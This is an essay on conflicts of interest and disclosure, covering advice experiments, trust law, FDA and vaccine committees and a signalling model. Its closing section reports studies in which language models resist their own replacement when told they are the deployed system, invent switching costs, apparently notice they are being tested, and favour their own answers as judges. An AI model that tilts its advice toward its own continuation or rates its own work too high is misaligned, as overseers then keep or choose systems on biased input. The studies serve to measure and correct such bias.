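In the experiments so far, the researchers assigned advisers a conflict they could not get rid of. Advisers outside the laboratory often have a choice. A doctor can refuse a drug company's gifts, and a financial adviser can charge fees instead of taking commissions. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether having this choice changes the effect of disclosure.

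Recipients guessed how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in, but could see only nine of them. They earned $5 if they came within 10 of the right number. Their advisers knew the exact number. In the first experiment, every adviser had a conflict, earning $5 if the recipient guessed too high, or $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. In the other two experiments, advisers could choose to be paid either $10 for a guess at least 100 too high or $5 for an accurate one.

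| Experiment | Result | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conflict unavoidable | Average advice above the true number | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| | Recipients who guessed correctly | 27.5% | 13% |
| 2. Conflict avoidable | Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| | Average advice above the true number | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| | Recipients who guessed correctly | 14% | 35% |
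| 3. Conflict avoidable | Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% |
| | Average advice above the true number | 57 dots | 23 dots |
| | Recipients who guessed correctly | 30% | 51% |

The first experiment reproduced the coin-jar result, although the difference in correct guesses was not quite significant. When advisers could refuse the conflict of interest, disclosure helped recipients. In the second experiment, advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average than those who accepted it, and most who refused gave ethical reasons.

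The third experiment also let some advisers decide whether to disclose. The researchers told recipients when an adviser had chosen not to, so silence looked suspicious. About 23% of these advisers accepted the conflict, and 52% of their recipients guessed correctly, similar to the results under mandatory disclosure. Every adviser who refused the conflict disclosed that. Voluntary disclosure might work less well when recipients don't notice that an adviser hasn't disclosed.

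Disclosure helped mainly by reducing the number of advisers who had a conflict of interest. It did little for recipients whose advisers accepted one. In the third experiment, those advisers exaggerated by about 145 dots with or without mandatory disclosure, and their recipients earned very little either way.

The sums were also small. It is easier to give up a chance of $10 than half of a profitable imaging company. Sah and Loewenstein reply that disclosure is a stronger deterrent when the payment is larger, because a larger payment looks worse when disclosed. They point to Washington, D.C., which required drug companies to disclose their marketing costs. Marketing spending there, including gifts to doctors, fell between 2007 and 2010, though they could not tell whether the doctors or the companies had cut back. The early American rule on publishing auditors' fees may have discouraged some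 consulting in the same way.

### Reputation, sanctions and obvious lies

Other researchers have added features of real markets to the experiments. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when recipients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that disclosure helped when recipients could punish bad advisers, and Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first, as doctors do.

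In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that these experiments made deception unrealistically plain. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, and many of them gave figures outside it. The feedback often showed recipients that the adviser had lied. In Church and Kuang's experiment, if a recipient asked for sanctions, the system automatically punished any adviser who had given bad advice. Church and Kuang acknowledged that sanctions would be weaker where bad advice might just be bad luck.

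The objection to Sah's work is that in some of her designs, the medical advisers knew that the option they stood to gain from was clearly worse for the patient, while the financial advisers could plausibly believe in theirs. The medical advisers may therefore have held back because they had no excuse for recommending it. Cain and Banker say that when Sah removed this difference, the results showed only that disclosure reduces deliberate lying under medical norms.

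They think real conflicts are usually harder to detect. A doctor who takes consulting fees from an opioid maker may sincerely believe her patient needs the drug, and if the patient does badly, nobody can easily show the fees were to blame. The house-price study supports this view. Its advisers worked with the same person for four rounds, with some feedback, and still exaggerated more after a disclosure.

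Their criticism also applies to the experiments they defend, some of which Cain helped to run. The coin-jar advisers suggested figures well above their own private estimates, which means many of them were exaggerating on purpose. An adviser who believes her own advice may not plan to exaggerate when she has to disclose a stake, though she might still relax her standards a little. Neither group of experiments provides much evidence about how disclosure affects sincere advisers, who may be the most common kind.

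The objection is weaker against the finding that disclosure makes advisers refuse conflicts of interest. Disclosure can have this effect without anyone catching a lie, because it only has to reveal the tie. However, an adviser who is sure that the tie does not affect her may see no ethical reason to give it up.

### Expert recipients

Students guessing the value of coins may be poor at discounting conflicted advice because they have no experience of doing so. Researchers who review papers for medical journals should do better, since they know the subject and can examine the methods. Most journals require authors to disclose conflicts of interest, partly so that readers can correct for bias.

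*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, with 838 reviewers and 1,480 papers submitted between 2014 and 2018. The journal did not normally show reviewers the authors' disclosures. For the trial, software assigned some of each paper's reviewers to receive them by email within a day of getting the paper. This let the researchers compare reviews of the same paper by people who had and had not seen the disclosures.

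The disclosures had no detectable effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who saw them gave papers an average of 2.74, and reviewers who didn't gave 2.70. For papers whose authors had reported a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with disclosure and 2.85 without. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −0.05 to 0.26, so even a small average penalty is unlikely.

Social pressure is an unlikely explanation, because the reviewers worked in private and did not know the authors' names. The reviewers said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them. But when asked what score they would have given in the other group, they gave almost the same scores as their real ones. UCSF, where one of the researchers worked, suggests in *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) that reviewers had no clear guidelines on how a conflict should affect their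 evaluation.

The reviewers may also have been right not to lower their scores, because a company can pay for a good study, and a reviewer who has checked the methods might reasonably ignore who paid. But other research has found that industry-funded trials favor the sponsor more often than other trials do, even after allowing for study quality, so a careful reading of the methods may miss some of the bias.

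In *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, Graham, Grundy and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 studies of conflict policies in medical research. They concluded that disclosure policies are common but inconsistently enforced, and not particularly effective at reducing the risk of bias. Only 16 of the studies examined the effects of a policy, and only three of those were controlled experiments. Most of the research covered disclosure by authors, so the review provides little evidence that a ban would work better. Sah (2023) nevertheless argues in *The paradox of disclosure* that policy should shift from revealing conflicts to resolving them.

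### When disclosure is useful

Disclosure has the best experimental support where advisers can avoid the conflict, because recipients then benefit without having to correct for biased advice. For this to work, the adviser must know about the duty to disclose before she takes on the stake. A doctor considering buying a scanner might decide against it if she would have to tell every patient, but a doctor who already owns one has less reason to sell it.

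If the conflict is unavoidable, recipients need to know the direction and size of the bias, and a notice like the scanner owner's leaves out the size. Even a figure for the usual bias could mislead them, because disclosure can change the advice. In the house-price study, advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $32,000 more than advisers without one. A buyer who subtracted $32,000 from the advice she received after a disclosure would still be about $19,000 above the neutral figure. She would also need to know how advisers behave when they disclose. Disclosure may make advisers harder to predict too, since the coin-jar suggestions varied much more from adviser to adviser after a disclosure. Many rounds of feedback might teach recipients the right correction, as Koch and Schmidt's results suggest, but most people buy too few houses to get that much feedback.

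A second source can replace some of this knowledge. When Cain and colleagues gave recipients advice from two people, one with a conflict and one without, recipients gave less weight to the conflicted advice. But this seemed to work only if recipients got both opinions at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. The patient with the headaches would rarely meet all three conditions. She would usually have to pay for a second opinion and wait for it, and by then she would already have the first doctor's recommendation in mind. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson repeats and extends the coin-jar experiment and suggests making second opinions mandatory or subsidising them.

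Recipients also have to feel free to refuse. Sah and colleagues found that people felt less pressure to comply when they could decide in private or change their minds later, and when the disclosure came from an outside source. A clinic could apply this by having someone else explain the doctor's stake and letting the patient decide at home. These steps remove one reason to follow bad advice, but the patient still has to recognise that the advice is bad. The journal reviewers could mark a paper down without facing its authors, but learning about a conflict did not lead them to do so.

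## The case for a ban, premise by premise

The journal reviewers' failure to act on disclosures does not mean that journals should refuse every paper by an author with a conflict, because they would lose good papers along with biased ones. To justify a ban, its supporters have to defend five premises:

1. The adviser's stake biases the advice.
2. Recipients can't correct for the bias, even when they know about the stake.
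3. Reviewing the advice case by case costs too much or misses too much.
4. Recipients can get adequate advice from someone with no conflict, or can decide without advice.
5. The ban does not push the conflict somewhere less visible.

If a premise is false for nearly all the advice a ban would cover, the ban is a mistake. If it is false for only some, the regulator may be able to keep the ban and add an exception. But the exception has to depend on something easy to check, such as the size of a shareholding. Otherwise the regulator has to judge cases one by one, which the ban was supposed to avoid.

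### Does the stake bias the advice?

The evidence for bias is strong for doctors who refer patients to their own scanners and much weaker for auditors who sell consulting. It can also vary between advisers doing the same job. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on some of the medicines it reviews, and many of these experts have also worked for drug companies. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory affairs professionals, members whose only financial ties were to the company behind the drug tended to vote in its favor, while members who also had ties to other companies did not.

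This has a plausible explanation. Suppose one cardiologist consults only for the maker of a new heart drug, while another consults for the maker and two of its rivals. Approval would please the first cardiologist's only client but could hurt two of the second's. The second cardiologist also depends less on any one client. However, experts who attract several clients may differ from other experts in ways unrelated to money.

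If the pattern is real, it weakens the case for a broad ban but leaves room for a narrower one. A rule against all industry ties would exclude many members whose votes show no bias towards the sponsor. The FDA instead automatically excluded anyone who had invested more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, in an affected company, and it could allow smaller investments (Lurie and colleagues, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, 2006). This threshold depended on the size of the stake, but the later study suggests that whether the expert has ties to anyone else also matters.

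If an adviser's stake did not bias the advice, the only argument for a ban would be public confidence, as with the SEC's rules for auditors. But proof of bias does not by itself justify a ban, because biased advice can still be useful.

### Can recipients correct for it?

In experiments, recipients usually corrected too little for an adviser's bias. Economists have studied a more favorable case, in which the recipient is perfectly rational and knows exactly how biased the adviser is. The standard model is from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The version below, which assumes squared losses and that every value is equally likely, is a common teaching example, as in lecture slides from Columbia University.

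Suppose a saver is deciding what share of her savings to put into an annuity. The best share for her, m, lies between 0 and 1. Her adviser knows m, but she considers every value equally likely. The adviser sends her a message, and she chooses a share, y. Her loss is (y − m)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. The adviser's loss is (y − m − b)², so the adviser wants her to put in b more than is best for her. Both know b, but she can't check the message, and the adviser faces no penalty for lying.

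She can't correct the advice by subtracting b, because the adviser would exaggerate more to offset the correction. If b is 0.1 and she believes whatever the adviser says, the adviser will say m + 0.1. If she starts subtracting 0.1, the adviser will say m + 0.2. The same happens with every further correction, so she can't learn m from an exact figure. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser can then credibly report only which of several intervals m lies in.

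When b is 0.1, there can be at most two intervals, "low" and "high". Call the boundary between them a. A saver who hears "low" chooses the middle of the low interval, a/2, and one who hears "high" chooses (1 + a)/2. If m is exactly at the boundary, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, so the adviser's preferred share, a + b, must be halfway between the saver's two choices:

a + b = (1 + 2a)/4, which gives a = 1/2 − 2b.

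With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. The saver puts in 15% if she hears "low" and 65% if she hears "high". If her best share is 30%, the adviser wants 40%, which is 25 percentage points from either choice.

The average squared error in an interval of width w is w²/12, and m falls in that interval with probability w. The saver's expected loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without advice, she would choose 0.5 and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. So the biased advice reduces her expected loss by more than 60%, even though she rightly distrusts it.

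As b rises, the low interval shrinks. At b = 0.25 it disappears, and from then on the advice carries no information.

Now consider a saver who trusts the adviser completely. The adviser tells her m + b, she follows the advice, and she loses b². (For simplicity, y can go slightly above 1.)

| Bias, b | Loss if she trusts fully | Loss if she discounts rationally | Loss with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
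| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The figures for the rational case assume the most informative outcome the model allows, because the model also always allows one in which the adviser says nothing useful and the saver ignores the advice.

The trusting saver does better than the rational one until b is about 0.29, the square root of 1/12, above which she would be better off with no advice. She does well at lower levels of bias because an adviser who expects her to believe the message has no reason to blur it. But a saver who knows about the bias can't just decide to be trusting. She would have to commit herself, perhaps by letting the adviser make the decision. Even then, trust may not be the better policy if the adviser also chooses what to find out. Deimen and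 Szalay (2017) show that an expert with the power to decide gathers the information most useful to himself, while one who has to persuade the decision-maker may gather information equally useful to both of them. In those cases, the decision-maker does better by asking for advice than by handing over the decision.

An independent adviser who is unbiased but less knowledgeable might replace the biased one. If the independent adviser's errors have variance v, a saver who follows the advice loses v. She does better than she would by trusting the biased adviser if v is below b². With b = 0.1, the independent adviser's typical error must be below 10 percentage points. A saver who rationally discounts the biased advice gains from switching even if that error is as high as 17 points, because she was getting less from the biased adviser to begin with.

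Bias alone therefore doesn't justify a ban. In this model, a rational saver never does worse with advice than without it, however biased the advice, because she can always ignore it. A ban helps her only if it brings in a better adviser. If no one replaces the biased adviser, a ban can still help a trusting saver, but only if the bias is large.

Real recipients discount advice a little, so they are somewhere between these two. On the model's scale, which runs from the lowest possible value to the highest, advisers in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated by about 0.17 without disclosure and about 0.36 with it. Because 0.29 lies between these figures, disclosure could turn useful advice into harmful advice for a fully trusting recipient. The comparison is rough, because the estimators saw the jars themselves and did not follow the advice completely.

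If recipients could correct for the bias well enough, disclosure would be enough and the case for a ban would fail. If only some recipients could, such as professional investors, the regulator could exempt advice to them from the ban. But the journal reviewers' scores suggest that expertise alone may not be enough to correct for the bias.

### Can somebody check each case?

A court or regulator might be able to judge conflicted advice even when its recipients can't, but trust law has long assumed that courts should not try. A trustee manages property for someone else, the beneficiary. If a trustee buys a house from the trust, the traditional rule lets the beneficiary cancel the sale just by showing that the trustee was on both sides of it. Courts call this the "no further inquiry" rule, as the Yale law professor John Langbein explains in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005).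 The trustee cannot defend the sale by showing that she acted honestly, that the price was fair or even that the trust made money. An Ohio court wrote in 1875 that judges cancel such deals "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud."

Only the beneficiary can cancel the sale. The beneficiary can take the house back if it later rises in value or let the sale stand if it falls, so buying anything from the trust is very risky for a trustee.

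The main reason for the rule was the fear that a dishonest trustee, who controls the trust's records, could hide the evidence a court would need. Langbein replies that this fear is out of date. When the rule took shape two centuries ago, the courts that enforced trusts were poor at establishing facts. Since then, procedure and record-keeping have improved, and trustees have to disclose more.

He also argues that conflicts of interest are everywhere and that many are harmless or useful. For example, the dentist who tells him he needs a $1,000 gold crown also profits from supplying it. The law could require one dentist to diagnose and another to treat, but patients would then pay for two examinations and wait for two appointments. Langbein thinks this would cost more than the unnecessary crowns it would prevent. In a more serious example, the relative who decides whether to end an unconscious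 patient's life support may also inherit from the patient. The model law he cites allows this conflict because a close relative is the person most likely to know what the patient would want. It also lets other relatives go to court and lets doctors refuse instructions that violate accepted medical standards.

Trust law already allows many exceptions to its ban on conflicts. The person who sets up a trust can authorise a conflict, and statutes let a bank trustee deposit trust money with itself. A trustee can also ask a court to approve a deal in advance, and the court considers whether it is in the beneficiary's best interest. If courts can answer that question before a deal, Langbein sees no reason to forbid them to answer it afterwards. He would still presume that a conflicted deal is invalid, but would let the trustee save it by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best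 interest.

His case depends on how much a review costs and how much it catches. Suppose 100 trustees each buy something from their trusts. In 80 of the sales, the trust gains $5,000 compared with selling to a stranger, and in the other 20 it loses $50,000. A ban gives up $400,000 of gains to prevent $1 million of losses. Now suppose the law allows the sales but requires a review of each one, which costs $10,000, and the reviews catch half of the bad sales. The trusts keep the $400,000 but lose $500,000 on the bad sales that the reviews miss and spend $1 million on reviews, so they would be $1.1 million better off with a ban. If each review cost $1,000 and the reviews caught 18 of the 20 bad sales, the trusts would be $200,000 better off without a ban.

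Critics can reply that Langbein is too optimistic about detection. The person who set up the trust is often dead, so Langbein relies partly on lawyers who deal with the same trustees repeatedly and know their reputations. Melanie Leslie, another law professor, whose sterner view he acknowledges, fears that these lawyers will try to please the banks that act as trustees to get more business from them. If so, the lawyers have a conflict too. The beneficiary also has to suspect something and pay for a lawsuit before any court will look at the deal, even if the trustee has the burden of proof.

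The strict rule also has a defence that holds even when evidence is easy to get. A trustee who may deal with herself has power over the beneficiary even if she never abuses it, and the rule takes that power away. This argument applies less to the dentist, because an unhappy patient can find another one, while a beneficiary often can't dismiss the trustee.

The law has moved toward Langbein's position for some advisers and agents, but not for trustees. A note on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, quotes a model law for people who manage someone else's affairs under a power of attorney. Under that law, an agent who acts with care and in the other person's best interest is not liable merely because the agent also benefits. The note describes this as weakening the duty of loyalty, and the stricter standard as still the default for trustees.

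Langbein accepts a complete ban where the temptation is strong and misconduct is hard to detect. His examples are an athlete who bets on her own team's games and a lawyer who represents both sides in a lawsuit. This test seems a better guide than a general claim that conflicts are harmful or that they are harmless. An appraiser can estimate the fair price of a house after a trustee has bought it, but it is much harder to tell whether a patient with headaches needed a scan or whether an auditor should have asked one more question. If reviewers can check a whole class of advice easily and reliably, the case for banning it fails. If they can do so only for some transactions, such as sales of shares with a public market price, the ban needs an exception for those.

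### Would anyone be left to ask?

A ban can make recipients worse off if nobody suitable replaces the advisers it excludes, as critics of the British commission ban say happened to small savers. Lurie and colleagues provide some evidence on this from a study of 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict, but members withdrew because of a conflict in only about 1% of cases.

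The researchers could analyze votes on a specific drug at 76 meetings. People with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely as colleagues at the same meeting to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). When the researchers excluded the votes of people with conflicts, the result became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favorable at eight and no different at four, but the majority did not change at any meeting.

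The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reports that supporters of the FDA took this result as proof that its disclosure policy was working. But the result also supports a ban, because the committees would apparently have reached the same decisions without the conflicted votes. The recount is weak evidence for either side, though, because it removes conflicted members' votes but not what they said in the discussion, which may have misled their colleagues or taught them something important. Also, 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous, so no recount could have changed their outcomes.

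People with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug, even though approval might hurt the competitor. Ties to the maker itself had no clear effect, but that test covered only 11 meetings. The researchers suggest that people with any kind of industry tie may be more sympathetic to industry. If so, selling their shares or giving up their consulting might not change how they vote.

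A 2005 meeting on three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors, which was outside the main study, had a different outcome. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted advisers, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Conflicts may therefore decide an important meeting even if they make no difference at most others.

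Lurie and colleagues believed that the FDA could find enough experts without conflicts, because seven of the 16 committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. This does not prove that the other nine could have done the same, since fields may differ in how many experts work with industry. The rate was 10% on the committee for reproductive health drugs and 51% on the one for anesthetics. No cardiologist took part in a meeting about the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. With planning, the FDA might have avoided this by inviting another cardiologist.

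If experts without conflicts are scarce only in some specialties, a ban needs exceptions only in those specialties. The regulator can grant waivers to experts it cannot replace, as the FDA does for its vaccine committee. Waivers need not become routine. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) found that, on average, only 1.9% of those attending that committee's voting meetings from 2016 to 2024 had a reported conflict.

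The same researchers also examined another vaccine committee, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. ACIP became the subject of a much larger dispute. According to AJMC, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members in June 2025, saying he wanted to restore public trust. He called the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers* reports that he had claimed at his confirmation hearing that 97% of its members had conflicts.

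Kanter and colleagues traced the 97% claim to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. The CDC's records gave very different figures.

| Members with a reported conflict at ACIP voting meetings | Average share |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 42.8% |
| 2000–2007 | 27.8% |
| 2008–2015 | 13.1% |
| 2016–2024 | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 5.0% |

Most of the recent conflicts involved research funding. Since 2016, less than 1% of members have had conflicts involving consulting fees, shares or royalties. Think Global Health found that only one of the 17 people Kennedy removed had reported potential conflicts. She had run vaccine trials, and she withdrew from discussions and decisions about the vaccines related to her research.

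These figures depend on what members reported, so they could be too low or too high. The CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members* says the chair asks for conflicts at the start of each meeting and before each vote, but a member could still leave something out. The USC Schaeffer Center, where Kanter works, notes that some members may have reported ties that the government does not count as conflicts. Lurie is a former FDA official, but he also wrote the 2006 study that criticised the agency's committees, so it would be unfair to dismiss him as a defender of industry.

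On this evidence, the removal went far beyond what a ban on financial conflicts would have required. A ban would have affected at most one of the 17 members, and recusal had already dealt with her conflict.

In March 2026, District Judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of the replacements and set aside the new committee's votes. He ruled that Kennedy had broken a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced. *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026) reports his finding that only six of the committee's 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The committee had not met again by October 6, when the government asked an appeals court to lift the block on the appointees, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Some of the appeal judges questioned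 whether Murphy had explained why he could block the appointments. The appeal was still pending later that month, when the health department was seeking another round of members, as tdefender reports in *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*.

Without a working committee, patients can end up paying for new vaccines themselves. Most private health plans in the United States must cover a vaccine without charge once the committee recommends it and the recommendation takes effect. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 for a newly approved flu vaccine because the committee had not recommended it. If the next recommendations come in January 2027, some plans may not have to cover the newly recommended vaccines until January 2029, though insurers can choose to cover them sooner. The government blames the court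 order for the delay, while the medical groups that sued blame the appointments.

Having no financial stake does not make an adviser competent. In the annuity model, a saver who trusts an independent adviser does worse than with no adviser if the variance of the adviser's errors is above 0.083. So where a decision depends on expert advice, a ban fails without adequate replacements, at least until the regulator can find or train some. Britain gave financial advisers about four years to prepare for its commission ban, whereas the US health department removed the entire vaccine committee at once.

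### Where does the conflict go?

A ban may also move a conflict instead of removing it, as when doctors brought scanners into their own practices under an exception to the Stark law. At the FDA's drug committees, a conflict can move to the members of the public who may speak at each meeting. The FDA encouraged these speakers to disclose conflicts but did not require it. Of the 771 speakers Lurie and colleagues counted, at least 37% had a financial conflict, a higher rate than among committee members. Of the speakers' conflicts, 89% involved the company whose drug was under review, compared with 22% of the members' conflicts. Only six speakers said how much money was involved.

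Drug companies paid for speakers' flights to meetings 47 times. In at least 32 cases, a group that appeared to represent patients had received money from a company the meeting could affect. One committee member withdrew because he had invented a competing product, then presented in the public session of the same meeting, though he disclosed his conflict.

These figures do not prove that restricting members caused companies to use speakers instead, since the companies might have flown the speakers in anyway. A better test would compare the number of sponsored speakers before and after a committee tightened its rules. Speakers also have no vote, so moving a conflict from the committee to the public session probably reduces its influence.

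A ban on financial ties can also favor advisers with interests that nobody has to declare. The National Memo's *Judge Rejects RFK Jr's Unfit Vaccine Committee In Sweeping Decision*, an opinion piece, argues that many of Kennedy's first appointees already had strong opinions about vaccines, and that the law treats such bias as a possible conflict. The article found no evidence that these appointees had received the necessary waivers, but the public database of advisory committees had been out of service for months, so this is only weak evidence that the waivers were missing. A rule that covers only money is easier to enforce, but it doesn't exclude advisers who have strong non-financial reasons to prefer one answer.

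Whether a ban reduces harm depends on how many of the conflicts it stops come back in another form, and how much harm they do then. Suppose a ban stops 100 conflicted recommendations a year, but some return. If each does as much harm as before, the ban still helps unless all 100 return. If each does twice as much harm because nobody is looking for it, the ban helps only if fewer than 50 return.

It is unclear whether hidden conflicts do more harm than disclosed ones to the person receiving the advice. In the coin-jar experiment, recipients did worse when they knew about the conflict. But hidden conflicts are clearly worse for regulators, who can't restrict ties they don't know about or measure whether the ban is working.

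A ban has failed if most of the conflicts return in a form that regulators can't see and that does at least as much harm. If the new form is visible, regulators can respond, often by broadening the rule. The FDA could, for example, require speakers in the public session to disclose who paid for their travel, or refuse to hear those whose travel the sponsor paid for. Regulators can also require advisers to report their ties even where a ban applies, which helps reveal conflicts that have taken a new form.

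## When AI input into oversight is conflicted

Doctors, auditors, brokers and committee members have conflicts of interest because they can gain money, business or influence. An AI system owns no shares and earns no commission, so any conflict of interest it has must come from something else.

Suppose a hospital uses model A to answer its doctors' questions, and a committee, acting as overseer, has to decide whether to replace it with a newer model, B. The committee wants an AI system to compare the two. The comparison could be conflicted in four ways.

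| Source of the AI input | What plays the part of the stake | How it could tilt the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A itself | A's continued use, or the rating of A's answers | A recommends keeping A, or ranks its own answers too high |
| Another model from A's family | Resemblance, through shared training data, methods or ancestry | The judge overrates answers that resemble its own |
| A model from another family whose developer resells A | The developer's income | Training or instructions favor what the developer sells |
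| An assistant that reports to the manager who chose A | The manager's approval | The assistant gives the answer that the manager seems to want |

Several of these often apply at once. For example, the Claude model that reviewed Anthropic's August risk assessment came from the model family being assessed and was working for the company that wrote the assessment and sells the models.

### A tilt is enough

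A can have this kind of conflict without wanting anything, just as a doctor can have one without a bad motive. The hospital committee only needs to know whether A's advice is biased towards keeping A, compared with advice from a judge unconnected to A. If it is, the hospital will keep A too often, whatever causes the bias.

Conflicts of interest are in one respect easier to study in AI advisers than in doctors, because researchers can give a model the same case thousands of times and change only its connection with the outcome. A regulator can find out which doctors own shares in a scanner, but can't rerun a consultation to see what a doctor would have advised without them.

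### The same figures from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's advice about replacing an AI system depends on its own role in the replacement. They generated 1,000 scenarios, each with the scores of a deployed system and a candidate replacement on three to five standard tests. The candidate's average score was always higher, by up to five percentage points, but the gap was below two points in about half of the scenarios. Each of 23 models made every decision twice from identical scores, once when told that it was the deployed system and once when told that it was the candidate.

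The researchers counted a reversal when a model recommended keeping the deployed system while playing that system but recommended replacing it while playing the candidate. A model could reasonably consider a one-point gain too small to justify switching, but then it should have said so in both roles.

Reversal rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40%. The rate was 20.3% for GPT-5.1 Chat and 61.3% for GPT-5.2 Chat, so one version's result may not predict the next version's. When playing the deployed system, models with high rates often cited switching costs and operational risks that the scenario did not mention, but when playing the candidate, they dismissed the same costs as negligible.

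Guessing would not produce this pattern. A model that flipped a coin each time would reverse in its own favor in 25% of scenarios and against its own side in another 25%, but the second kind of reversal was extremely rare.

The researchers also had the models compare the two systems as outsiders. The models' answers as the candidate mostly matched their answers as outsiders. Among the models with the highest reversal rates, answers given as the deployed system matched the outsider answers weakly or not at all, so most of the tilt came from resisting replacement. However, even as an outsider, gpt-oss-20b mostly recommended keeping the existing system when the gap was small.

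A harsher version of the test described the deployed system as a known security risk that was more likely to write malicious or vulnerable code. Reversal rates for the six models still ranged from 31% to 78%, higher than in the main test for three models and lower for the other three.

Longer reasoning reduced reversals. For gpt-oss-20b, the reversal rate fell from 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at its highest. But some models stated in their reasoning that they were being tested, and may have given the answer the test seemed to reward.

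A model with a low rate can also be an unfair judge. In a version with real models and their published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every challenger, including some with worse scores, in at least half of the trials. The model resembles the scanner owner who overcorrects and sends too few patients for scans. A hospital that followed such advice might replace a good system with a worse one.

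The test's main weakness is that no model really faced replacement. A model told "you are the candidate" may simply be playing the part, and Migliarini and colleagues do not claim to have measured its underlying motivations. This makes little difference to the hospital if A's instructions also tell it that it is A. But it suggests that having A compare two unnamed systems would be an easy remedy.

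### Hiding the names

Concealing identities works less well when the judge has to read the answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model answered 620 clinical questions that American doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without the models' names.

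The study measured a model's bias toward its own answer as the answer's average rank from the seven outside judges minus the rank the model gave it. If the outside judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is +2. Comparing ranks of the same answer keeps a model from appearing biased just because it writes good answers.

The average bias was 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight models favored their own answers. The average places in the table are calculated from the study's reported ranks and win rates.

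| Model | Average place from outside judges | Average place from itself | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

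Outside judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, and the model ranked them first almost every time, so it had little room to show a larger bias. The bias might be larger in a field where it answers less well.

The researchers then repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with the names visible, and the bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Since the bias was also present when the names were hidden, the judges probably respond to something in the text, such as style, format or the kind of evidence an answer uses. Removing the list of grading criteria made no clear difference. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

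These results do not show which judges were right, because doctors had not finished checking the answers and the outside judges were also AI models. A model might also prefer its own answers because it applies the same standard when writing and judging. The result also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the outside judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher than those judges did.

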